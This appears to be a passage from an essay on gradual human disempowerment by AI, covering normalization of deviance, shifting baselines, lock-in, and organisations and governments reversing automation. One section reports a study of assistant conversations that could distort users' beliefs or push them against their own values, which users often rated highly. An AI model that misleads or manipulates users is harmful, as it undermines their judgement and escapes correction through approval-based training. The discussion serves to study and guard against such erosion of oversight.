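People can also talk themselves into accepting a decline even when they keep excellent records. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this happening at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after the rubber O-rings in a booster rocket failed to seal a joint. Engineers had found erosion on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, decided that the joint still had a safety margin, and accepted that amount of damage. When later flights came back with more erosion, they compared it with what they had already accepted and raised the limit. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

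In her account, the engineers mostly followed the rules and documented the damage. On one flight, an O-ring eroded by a third of its radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three, because tests had shown that the ring would fail when the erosion reached a full radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

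The housing office could make the same mistake with the rate at which caseworkers overturn the AI system's recommendations. Suppose they overturn one in ten in the first year and one in fifteen in the second. Nothing terrible has happened, so a review accepts one in fifteen as normal. A year later the rate is one in twenty-five, which looks like a modest change from the figure the office last approved. The rate may have fallen because the system improved, and that possibility makes each revision easy to defend. To find out, the office could give caseworkers the same set of archived claims every year and mark their answers against the standard it used before it adopted AI.

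What people count as a problem can also depend on how often they meet one. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even after a warning or when they could earn money by being consistent. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

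If AI systems make fewer glaring errors each year, overseers might therefore become stricter about small ones, which would keep them alert. But if organisations hand over more and more important decisions, people may reserve their concern for the most extreme cases. The analogy is loose because the participants made quick judgements alone, while people in an institution can write down their criteria and argue about them.

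### A model of felt loss

A simple model shows how a moving baseline could hide a large loss. It is an illustration and does not estimate any real process. Suppose that conditions worsen by *g* points a year, and that each year people's sense of normal closes a fraction λ of the gap between itself and present conditions. After *t* years, the loss that people feel is

felt loss = (*g*/λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ).

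With *g* = 1 and λ = 0.2, people feel a loss of 1 point after one year, 3.4 after five and 4.5 after ten. After thirty years they have lost 30 points but feel a loss of just under 5. The felt loss levels off near *g*/λ because the baseline eventually falls as fast as conditions do. People are then in effect comparing the present with conditions five years earlier, a lag within the range that Moore and colleagues inferred from tweets.

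Suppose that people object once they feel a loss of 6 points. If conditions worsen by 1 point a year, they never object. If conditions worsen by 2 points a year, the felt loss approaches 10 points and passes 6 in the fifth year, when people have actually lost 10. Halving the rate of decline might double the time *T* before the loss becomes too hard to undo, but in this model nobody would use the extra time, because people would never object.

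Someone who compares each year with a fixed record of the original level notices the whole loss and objects after six years, even at the slower speed. Better memory also helps. If people's baseline moves only a tenth of the way toward the current level each year, they object in the ninth year. The model leaves out scandals, campaigners and sudden failures, any of which could lead people to object sooner.

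### Written records and golden ages

Defenders of gradual change can therefore reply that societies don't have to rely on memory. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and nobody's sense of normal affects the readings. Even a record made for another purpose can reveal a forgotten loss, as the Key West photographs did. But those photographs existed for decades before McClenachan measured the fish in them, so someone also has to examine a record in time.

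Another reply is that people often idealise the past. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found from surveys that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining, and that people had believed this for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality stayed about the same over time. So a remembered baseline can be too high as well as too low, and people may perceive a loss that never happened.

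This weakens the claim that slow harm always escapes notice, but it doesn't make correction much easier. If every generation complains of decline, officials have a reason to discount the complaint even when it is true. A caseworker who insists that the office used to make fairer decisions may be right, or may just miss the old days. Her manager can find out only if the office has kept some of the old decisions and the reasons for them.

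### What users of AI notice

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, gives some evidence on whether people notice when an AI system misleads them. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or what they do next.

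Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

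The trend is harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations, rising sharply around June 2025. Users were discussing more personal subjects, but this does not explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Deleting ordinary conversations protects users' privacy but removes the record that could best show how ordinary use has changed.

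Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They were above average when users had adopted a false belief, which most of them still held. Users therefore gave harmful conversations low ratings only when they had recognised the harm.

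This matters because AI companies use human preferences in training. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such responses were. Companies therefore can't rely on training on users' approval to correct the problem, at least while that approval reflects how people feel at the end of a conversation.

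These findings have limits. Anthropic's own models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers also studied single conversations and did not follow people over time. And they measured something narrower than gradual disempowerment. A caseworker who signs sensible recommendations all day without reading the files no longer influences the decisions, but a study like this could miss her because she might hold no false beliefs and regret nothing.

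### Which losses leave a record

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures of the wider loss for the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they would track the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed material AI produces and how many people form close relationships with AI. For the state, they suggest measuring AI's role in making policy and how complex legislation is, since people cannot easily control laws they need AI to understand.

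David Duvenaud, a co-author of that paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that another co-author, Deger Turan, and others were trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He said the work was very hard because it requires defining what a group of people wants and estimating what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Election results, for example, show how people voted, but an index of influence would also have to estimate how different government policy would have been if they had voted differently.

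Long-running statistics already track some kinds of human influence. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending has stayed at around 70%. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, their share of income would probably fall, and anyone could compare it with the old level. Governments also count employment, strikes and votes. But consumer spending could hold steady if people lived on government payments, and turnout could stay high while elections mattered less. Income records also wouldn't show the stage at which people keep their jobs and pay but stop making the decisions.

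Parliamentary transcripts show how a good record can miss the important change. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. Researchers can search the official transcript for phrases that AI systems use unusually often, but it does not show whether a member formed a view and asked for help expressing it, or asked the system what to think.

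No comparable long-running record shows how far firms and public offices have delegated their decisions to AI. The housing office and its ministry could each keep one at little expense, ideally starting before the office adopts the system. In Key West, commercial fishing had already thinned out the sharks before the first photographs were taken in 1956, so even the oldest pictures show a depleted reef. Similarly, if an office starts keeping records after its caseworkers have stopped reading most of the files, its baseline will be an already reduced level of human judgement.

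## Path dependence: why some steps are costly to undo

An office with good records may notice that its caseworkers now decide very little and want to reverse the change. The difficulty of reversing it depends on what has happened since the first step. Economists call a process path-dependent if today's options and their costs depend on earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. Collingridge saw that technologies become harder to change as they spread. Research on path dependence explains why this can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly, though critics doubt that path dependence does much harm.

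### How an early lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side gets ahead by chance, other drivers have reason to join it, and eventually everyone does. Offering individual drivers a small reward to switch would then achieve nothing.

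In Arthur's formal model, people choose one after another between two technologies, A and B, and keep what they choose. Part of a technology's value depends on the adopter's own tastes or circumstances. The rest grows with the number of earlier adopters, for instance because engineers improve a technology as people use it:

value of A = *a* + *r* × (number who have already chosen A)

value of B = *b* + *r* × (number who have already chosen B)

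In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert gives an example of two competing technologies, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of the potential adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later adopters. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, its lead is worth more than the 2 units that people who prefer B give up by choosing A, so they choose A too and the lead can only grow.

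Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each adopter, depending on who happens to come next. From an even start, it takes 441 adopters on average for one technology to get 21 ahead, and the two are equally likely to get there first. Someone who knew everyone's tastes but not the order in which they would choose could not predict the winner.

A worse tool can stay in place because it already has more users. Suppose every housing office would get 2 more units of benefit from tool B than from tool A if both had the same number of users, but A came first and has 30 more users. If that lead is worth 3 units to the next office, the office picks A. The offices would all be better off if they had all chosen B, but none of them gains by being the first to choose it.

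A ministry could pay new offices to choose B. Suppose existing users keep A, as in Arthur's model, and A leads by 30. The first new office needs 1 unit, the next needs 0.9, and so on until A's lead falls to 20, for a total of 5.5 units. If the ministry waits until A leads by 100, the first payment is 8 units and the total is 324. The lead is just over three times as large, but the total payment is almost sixty times as large. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) likewise concludes that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge a technology once it is locked in.

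A tool that is worse in the long run can also get ahead because it is better at first. Puffert repeats another of Arthur's examples, in which A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. Each person in turn picks A, which is worth 15 after fifty adopters. If the same fifty people had chosen B, it would be worth 19. Having caseworkers and AI share each decision might resemble B, awkward at first but better after practice, while full automation saves money straight away.

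A technology doesn't get locked in if it becomes less attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. Delegation to AI could have a similar limit. An office that automates its easiest claims first will find the remaining ones harder to automate, and may stop there. But if new caseworkers used to learn on the easy claims, human caseworkers will become less skilled too, and the office may automate the hard claims because nobody else can decide them.

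### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the standard keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Other designs later solved that problem, and some had a more sensible keyboard. David argued that QWERTY won because teachers of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, used it from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers, who could change their keyboards cheaply, adopted QWERTY.

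David also thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for Reason magazine. They found a copy of the Navy study held by a group that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while eighteen given more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study calculated the two groups' speeds differently, which cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had conducted the study himself, according to Earle Strong, who later ran a test for the US government.

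In Strong's test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who kept practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY's dominance was not a market failure.

Puffert agrees that retraining would not have been worthwhile, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. He also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the gap at 2% to 6%. The keyboard is therefore decent evidence that an early lead can last more than a century, but poor evidence that it does serious damage.

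### Harmless, regrettable and remediable lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when an office picks one of two equally good suppliers and stays with it. In the second, people choose well on the information they have but later regret the choice, and changing course is expensive. In the third, people know, or could have known, of a better arrangement that is worth the cost of switching, and still fail to adopt it.

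Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but count neither as a market failure. They doubt that the third happens often, because anyone who sees a large avoidable loss has a motive to prevent it. For example, the supplier of a better tool could sell it below cost to the first few offices and raise the price once others had adopted it. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thinks that a later defence of David also failed because it misunderstood this argument.

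Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for them. According to research by Peter Scott that Puffert describes, the railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of them. Replacement came only after the government nationalised the mines and the railways. Puffert considers this a failure of markets and institutions, but it counts as third-degree path dependence only if the benefits would have justified the cost of changing those institutions. Scott did not estimate that cost.

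Puffert also notes that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. This is a serious gap when people lose influence. If restoring human decisions would cost more than it saves, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that leaving the AI in place is not an error, but the people who no longer have a say might reasonably disagree. Gradual disempowerment could do great harm as a second-degree case, in which everyone acted sensibly on what they knew and going back is now too expensive.

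Some railways have also reversed their choice of gauge (the width of the track). By the 1870s, North America had six gauges in wide use, which made it difficult to send goods across the continent. Once that traffic grew, railway companies cooperated and quickly settled on one standard. Spain still has its own gauge, because converting the network would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert finds that incompatible gauges lasted where their networks had become large before anyone saw much value in converting them. In terms of the deadline *T*, Spain noticed the problem after conversion had come to cost more than it was willing to pay.

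An outside shock can also break lock-in. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects often cannot do so alone, because pesticides drift over from neighbouring fields and kill the insects. Yet Puffert reports that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes forced whole areas to change methods. A dramatic AI failure might likewise force a country's housing offices to change methods, if they still had an alternative.

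### Why political choices last

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that harmful lock-in occurs in private markets, but added that people know less about how lock-in works elsewhere. The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to lock-in and that some courses of action become "almost impossible to reverse".

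Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes four reasons Pierson gives for path dependence in politics. Political results depend on collective action, so one voter who changes her mind has little effect. Politics involves many institutions, and a reformer may have to change them together. People in power can use their authority to gain more of it. Politics is also so complex and opaque that voters struggle to tell which decision caused a bad result. A claimant cannot try out another ministry the way an office manager can try out another supplier's software.

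In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government had grown through a ratchet effect. In a war or depression, officials took on new powers. Afterwards they gave up only some of them, so the next crisis started from a higher level. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do. Officials could also use old powers for new purposes. When President Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933, he relied on a 1917 law about trade with wartime enemies.

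The end of the Second World War is a test of this claim. Federal spending fell from more than 40% of national output at the height of the war to about 11% in 1948, slightly above the 1940 level of just under 10%. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Spending later rose again, but the Korean War and the Cold War contributed heavily to that rise. Isolating a ratchet requires estimating what the government would have spent without the Second World War, which nobody can observe. Higgs's claim looks stronger for legal powers such as tax withholding, which survived demobilization, than for the size of the budget.

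Even formal powers sometimes disappear. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board that had controlled their fares and routes since 1938 closed at the end of 1984. Prohibition, which banned the sale of alcohol from 1920, was part of the US Constitution, yet the states ratified its repeal in 1933. Governments wanted the tax revenue during the Depression, and some breweries had survived by making near beer, so they could soon sell full-strength beer again. Both reversals had powerful supporters, and enough of the old industry or way of life remained for people to return to it. Delegation to AI may be harder to reverse, because the supporters of reversal may be weaker and less of the old way of doing things may remain.

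In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how accepting one step can make the next more likely. The first step may make the next cheaper, as when a city that already has street cameras adds face recognition. It may change attitudes, since some people assume that whatever the law allows is acceptable. A compromise can also be unstable because some people prefer either extreme to it.

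Suppose a hundred legislators must decide how housing offices may use AI. Forty want it to decide claims and would accept recommendations as a start. Thirty want it only to recommend, and would rather have no AI than let it decide. The other thirty want no AI, but half of them think recommendations are the worst option because caseworkers take the blame for decisions they don't really make.

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a bill to let AI decide cases immediately fails by 60 votes to 40. A bill to let AI only recommend decisions passes by 70 to 30. A later bill to let it decide then passes by 55 to 45, because fifteen members who would prefer no AI dislike the compromise even more than letting AI decide. Sixty members would still rather have no AI than this system, but if the expense of rehiring caseworkers deters eleven of them, a bill to remove the AI fails by 51 to 49.

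If the thirty moderates foresaw the later votes, they could prevent this by rejecting the first bill, but they would lose a compromise they wanted. A credible way to reverse the bill later would let them accept the compromise with less risk.

### How delegation to AI could lock in

Even before AI can replace anyone, an office can lose the human skills it would need to work without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls one cause of this anticipatory disinvestment. As in Collingridge's hedging circle, firms that expect AI to take over a task invest less in human skill at it, and so come to need the AI. Workers respond to the same expectation, so a student who expects AI to decide housing claims will probably train for something else, even if the housing office would still have hired her.

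A shortage of trained staff may not show at first. Suppose four of an office's twenty caseworkers retire each year, and four trainees finish a two-year course to replace them. The office expects AI to take over the casework, so it accepts no new trainees for three years. Staffing holds steady in the first year because the last four trainees finish the course. When the office realises that the AI isn't ready and restarts training, it is eight people short. A year later it is twelve short, and its first new recruits are still on the course.

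Other organisations may also adapt to the AI. The tax office might send income records in a format that only software can use, and landlords might have their own AI systems answer the office AI's questions. David called this technical interrelatedness, and it helps explain why railway gauges outlast the track and the trains. A railway that replaces a worn wheel needs one that fits the existing track. Likewise, an office that replaces part of an automated process will usually choose something that works with the rest, so it is unlikely to go back to a caseworker with a paper file.

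In David's history of the typewriter, manufacturers adapted their machines to typists because typists were expensive to retrain. An office with only five caseworkers left may instead fit their work around its software, because that is cheaper than rebuilding the software and the records around it to suit them.

An office can also become dependent on one supplier. If it has built its tests, instructions and staff training around one company's system, leaving may be worthwhile only after a very large price rise. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that early decisions about training data and rules of behaviour can carry over into later models. He also expects the spread of AI to be affected by the choice between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models that only their owner can run. With an open-weight model, an office could keep using a version it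 trusts after the supplier has moved to a newer one. Yet an office that can easily change AI suppliers may see even less reason to keep staff who can do the work without AI.

Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment exaggerate how smoothly it would proceed. In his view, Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh consider feedback that reinforces the risks but leave out feedback that would slow them. He expects workers who lose their jobs or autonomy to organise, and cites American screenwriters' strikes over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, which would leave some places less dependent on it than others.

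This is a fair criticism of any account in which people just watch. But Jedlička's historical examples show resistance more clearly than reversal. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but he concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs depend on AI and who would defend its expansion. If each step of delegation added to their number, their growing support would be a political form of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

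### Keeping a way back

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The law's supporters then have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. For example, a ministry could let housing offices automate decisions for three years, after which caseworkers would take over again unless parliament voted to extend the automation.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. The 2001 Patriot Act set expiry dates for sixteen surveillance provisions, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Colorado began setting expiry dates for state agencies in 1976 and many states copied it, but several later dropped or suspended the practice because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Britain's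 government brought back income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure. Parliament has renewed it ever since, and must now do so every year or the tax expires.

An expiry date guarantees a vote but doesn't make the alternative cheaper. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers by the third year, even legislators who dislike the system may renew it, as the eleven did in the earlier example. So the ministry would also need to keep a manual process running. It could have caseworkers decide one claim in ten without AI, which would take about two of the original twenty. If the office chose those claims at random, caseworkers would stay familiar with ordinary cases as well as odd ones, and legislators could compare the two sets of decisions before they voted.

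If people kept doing a tenth of the work, the office would still have staff who could train others and up-to-date procedures to teach them, though not enough staff to take over all the work at once. The office could also stop the AI for a week each year and record how many claims went undecided, which would give a better estimate than a written plan of how hard it would be to go back to human staff.

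Portability rules make it cheaper to leave a supplier. The European Union's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, gives customers of cloud services a right to move to another provider and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. Such a rule would help the housing office replace its AI system with another. To return to human decisions, the office would also need a contract that requires records a caseworker can read, including the evidence in each claim and the reason for the decision. The office should ask for this before it signs, while the supplier still wants its business and the old files are still in use.

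## Firms and governments that brought people back after automating

Few organisations keep a manual process running beside an automated one, but some have brought people back, usually after something had gone visibly wrong. How much of the human work they restored varies widely, and newspaper headlines are a poor guide to it.

### A bank, a payments company and a carmaker

In June 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. At the end of July, according to ITPro, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff answering the phones disagreed, and according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, calls were increasing, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work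 Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts in August.

The bank told Information Age that it had made an "error" and that the roles were not redundant after all. It apologised and let the workers choose between staying in their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with redundancy pay. Because only weeks had passed, it could offer them the same jobs without recruiting or training anyone.

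The staff also had an unusually easy case to make, because calls are simple to count and a team leader who has to answer the phone herself knows that there are too many. They would have struggled to show that the bot gave slightly worse advice than they did. Even so, the bank reversed only the 45 job cuts that it had linked to the voice bot. It had planned 90, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Neither the bank's statement nor the union's mentions withdrawing the bot.

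Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a more famous example but a much weaker one. In early 2024 it launched an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 full-time agents. In the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised customers would always be able to reach a person. The pilot scheme for new human agents began with two people, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

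About a week later, Siemiatkowski said the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant now did the work of about 800 people, still handled two-thirds of chats, and still matched human agents on customer satisfaction. He also said Klarna was hiring people for difficult conversations that it had previously outsourced. So the drop in quality may have been partly in the outsourced human service, or it may have been in something the satisfaction score did not measure.

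The company has continued to automate since then. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and that he did not think hiring was the right approach, according to the Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). Klarna averaged 2,588 full-time staff in the first half of 2026, down from 3,248 a year earlier and 6,075 in the first half of 2022 (*Interim report*, 2026). Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Munis's *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he does not plan layoffs because about a fifth of the staff leave each year anyway.

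These totals reveal little about customer service, because the agents the AI displaced worked for outside contractors. Siemiatkowski says they moved to other clients, according to CX Dive. Klarna's spending is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, customer service and operations cost $58 million, 14% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew by 27%, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). In the third quarter, the cost was $54 million, up from $53 million, and revenue grew by 12% (Klarna, 2026). Klarna does not publish what it spends on human agents alone, but there is no sign of a large return to human service in these figures. Customers regained the option of speaking to a person, while the company as a whole delegated more to AI.

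Ford brought back more people and took much longer to do it. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said in June 2026 that Ford's managers had relied increasingly on automated quality systems and were not getting the results they wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that quality problems cost the company billions of dollars and that Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years.

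Ford rehired some of these engineers, recruited others and promoted the rest, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), although many headlines said that it had rehired them all. Carscoops adds that some came from other carmakers. None of these accounts gives the number who had worked for Ford before. Poon said that experienced staff had left before they could pass on what they knew, so Ford had to look for similar knowledge wherever it could.

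Ford brought engineers back largely to make its automation work better. They now train junior staff, run compulsory meetings to look for faults, and improve the AI tools. Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests.

The results are good but hard to attribute. Ford rose from tenth to first among mass-market brands in a year, according to JD Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026), a survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Industry-wide improvement in new cars cannot explain a rise in rank, but nobody can separate the engineers' contribution from that of the new tests. Ford also remained the most recalled carmaker in America, with 51 recalls by late June covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator", since they mostly concern cars that Ford has already built. A company that relied on recalls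 to detect that it had lost too much expertise would therefore find out years late.

By its executives' account, IBM kept using AI and hired new people for different work, though it often appears in lists of companies that rehired people after replacing them with AI, including one in Information Age. In 2023 the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs within five years and that IBM would slow or pause hiring for such work. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources staff, while total employment had grown because IBM was hiring more programmers and salespeople. In February 2026 the head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that IBM would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that people said AI could do. IBM had rewritten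 those jobs so that, for example, new programmers spent less time on routine code and more with customers.

### Why the surveys disagree

In 2025, Orgvue reported that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made people redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. News reports often quoted only the 55%, which is about 21% of everyone surveyed. The figure measures regret, not rehiring, since a manager may wish she had dismissed different people, or handled the dismissals better, without wanting anyone back. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if executives believe that companies often plan badly.

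Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, forecast in February 2026 that half of the companies that had attributed customer service staff cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, often under different job titles. News reports sometimes present this forecast as a finding. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. If the forecast holds for that group, about one company in ten will have cut staff and then rehired.

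Visier, a workforce-analytics company, examined employment records from 142 companies with 2.4 million employees and found that about 5% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. This figure covers layoffs of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often companies reverse automation. It also excludes cases where a company hired someone new to fill an old job, as Ford sometimes did.

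The figures differ mainly because they count different things. If a company dismisses 100 people because of AI and later rehires five, Orgvue could count it as a company with regrets and Gartner could count it as one that rehired, while Visier would record that 95% of the workers never came back. Only Visier's figure indicates how much the company restored.

### Four governments

Government cases have better records, because courts and public inquiries have examined them. Most of the systems were also far simpler than modern AI.

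Under the Robodebt scheme, which began operating at scale in 2016, the Australian government looked for people it had overpaid in welfare. It took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the next six, the calculation showed her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and produced a debt she did not owe. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt the person had to find old payslips to prove the debt was wrong.

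People were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In early 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt. An appeal would have produced a more public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. The scheme also continued after an ombudsman's report and a parliamentary inquiry in 2017. In November 2019, facing a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and conceded that her debt was unlawful. It had wrongly claimed money from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method in 2014, before the scheme began.

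In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to automate accusations of fraud. The system flagged discrepancies and sent claimants an online questionnaire, often to accounts they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, it could issue a fraud finding, and they owed the money plus a penalty of four times the amount. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone a few months later. The state's auditor general did not publish critical reports until 2016.

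The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. But having staff take some part was nowhere near enough to make the findings reliable.

People had an even larger role in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The tax authority demanded a whole year's allowance back from parents over small errors, such as a missing signature, and wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications officials should examine, with nationality as one of the factors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials could see that an application had a high score but not why. They still made the decisions,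 and a strict reading of the law made them ruinous. Removing the model would have left much of the harm in place.

A lawyer for affected parents began challenging the authority in 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised it in 2017. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, helped by two persistent members of parliament, then uncovered how widespread the problem was. The highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming everything until October 2019. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the number has since grown. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

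In 2020, England took four days to back down from using an algorithm to set exam grades. The pandemic had closed schools, so teachers predicted their students' grades and ranked the students, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, adjusted the grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past performance. On August 13, students learned that the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the A-level grades their teachers had proposed. Students protested, the press covered individual cases, and many members of the governing party objected. On August 17, the government let each student keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Scotland had made a similar change the week before, so ministers in England already knew it could be done.

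| System | First challenge to reversal | Scale of harm | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About three years | About 433,000 people | A federal court case, after earlier criticism failed |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About five years | At least 26,000 parents | Press and parliament, then a change by the courts |
| MiDAS | Under two years | About 44,000 wrong findings | Claimants' lawsuit and public criticism |
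| England's exam grades | Four days | About 39% of proposed A-level grades lowered | Protests, press and members of parliament |

These times run from the first known challenge to the end of the disputed method. Compensation took much longer. Michigan's claimants reached a $20 million settlement only in 2022, and Dutch families were still waiting for payments years after the cabinet resigned. Some had lost their homes in the meantime.

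### Why some reversals were fast

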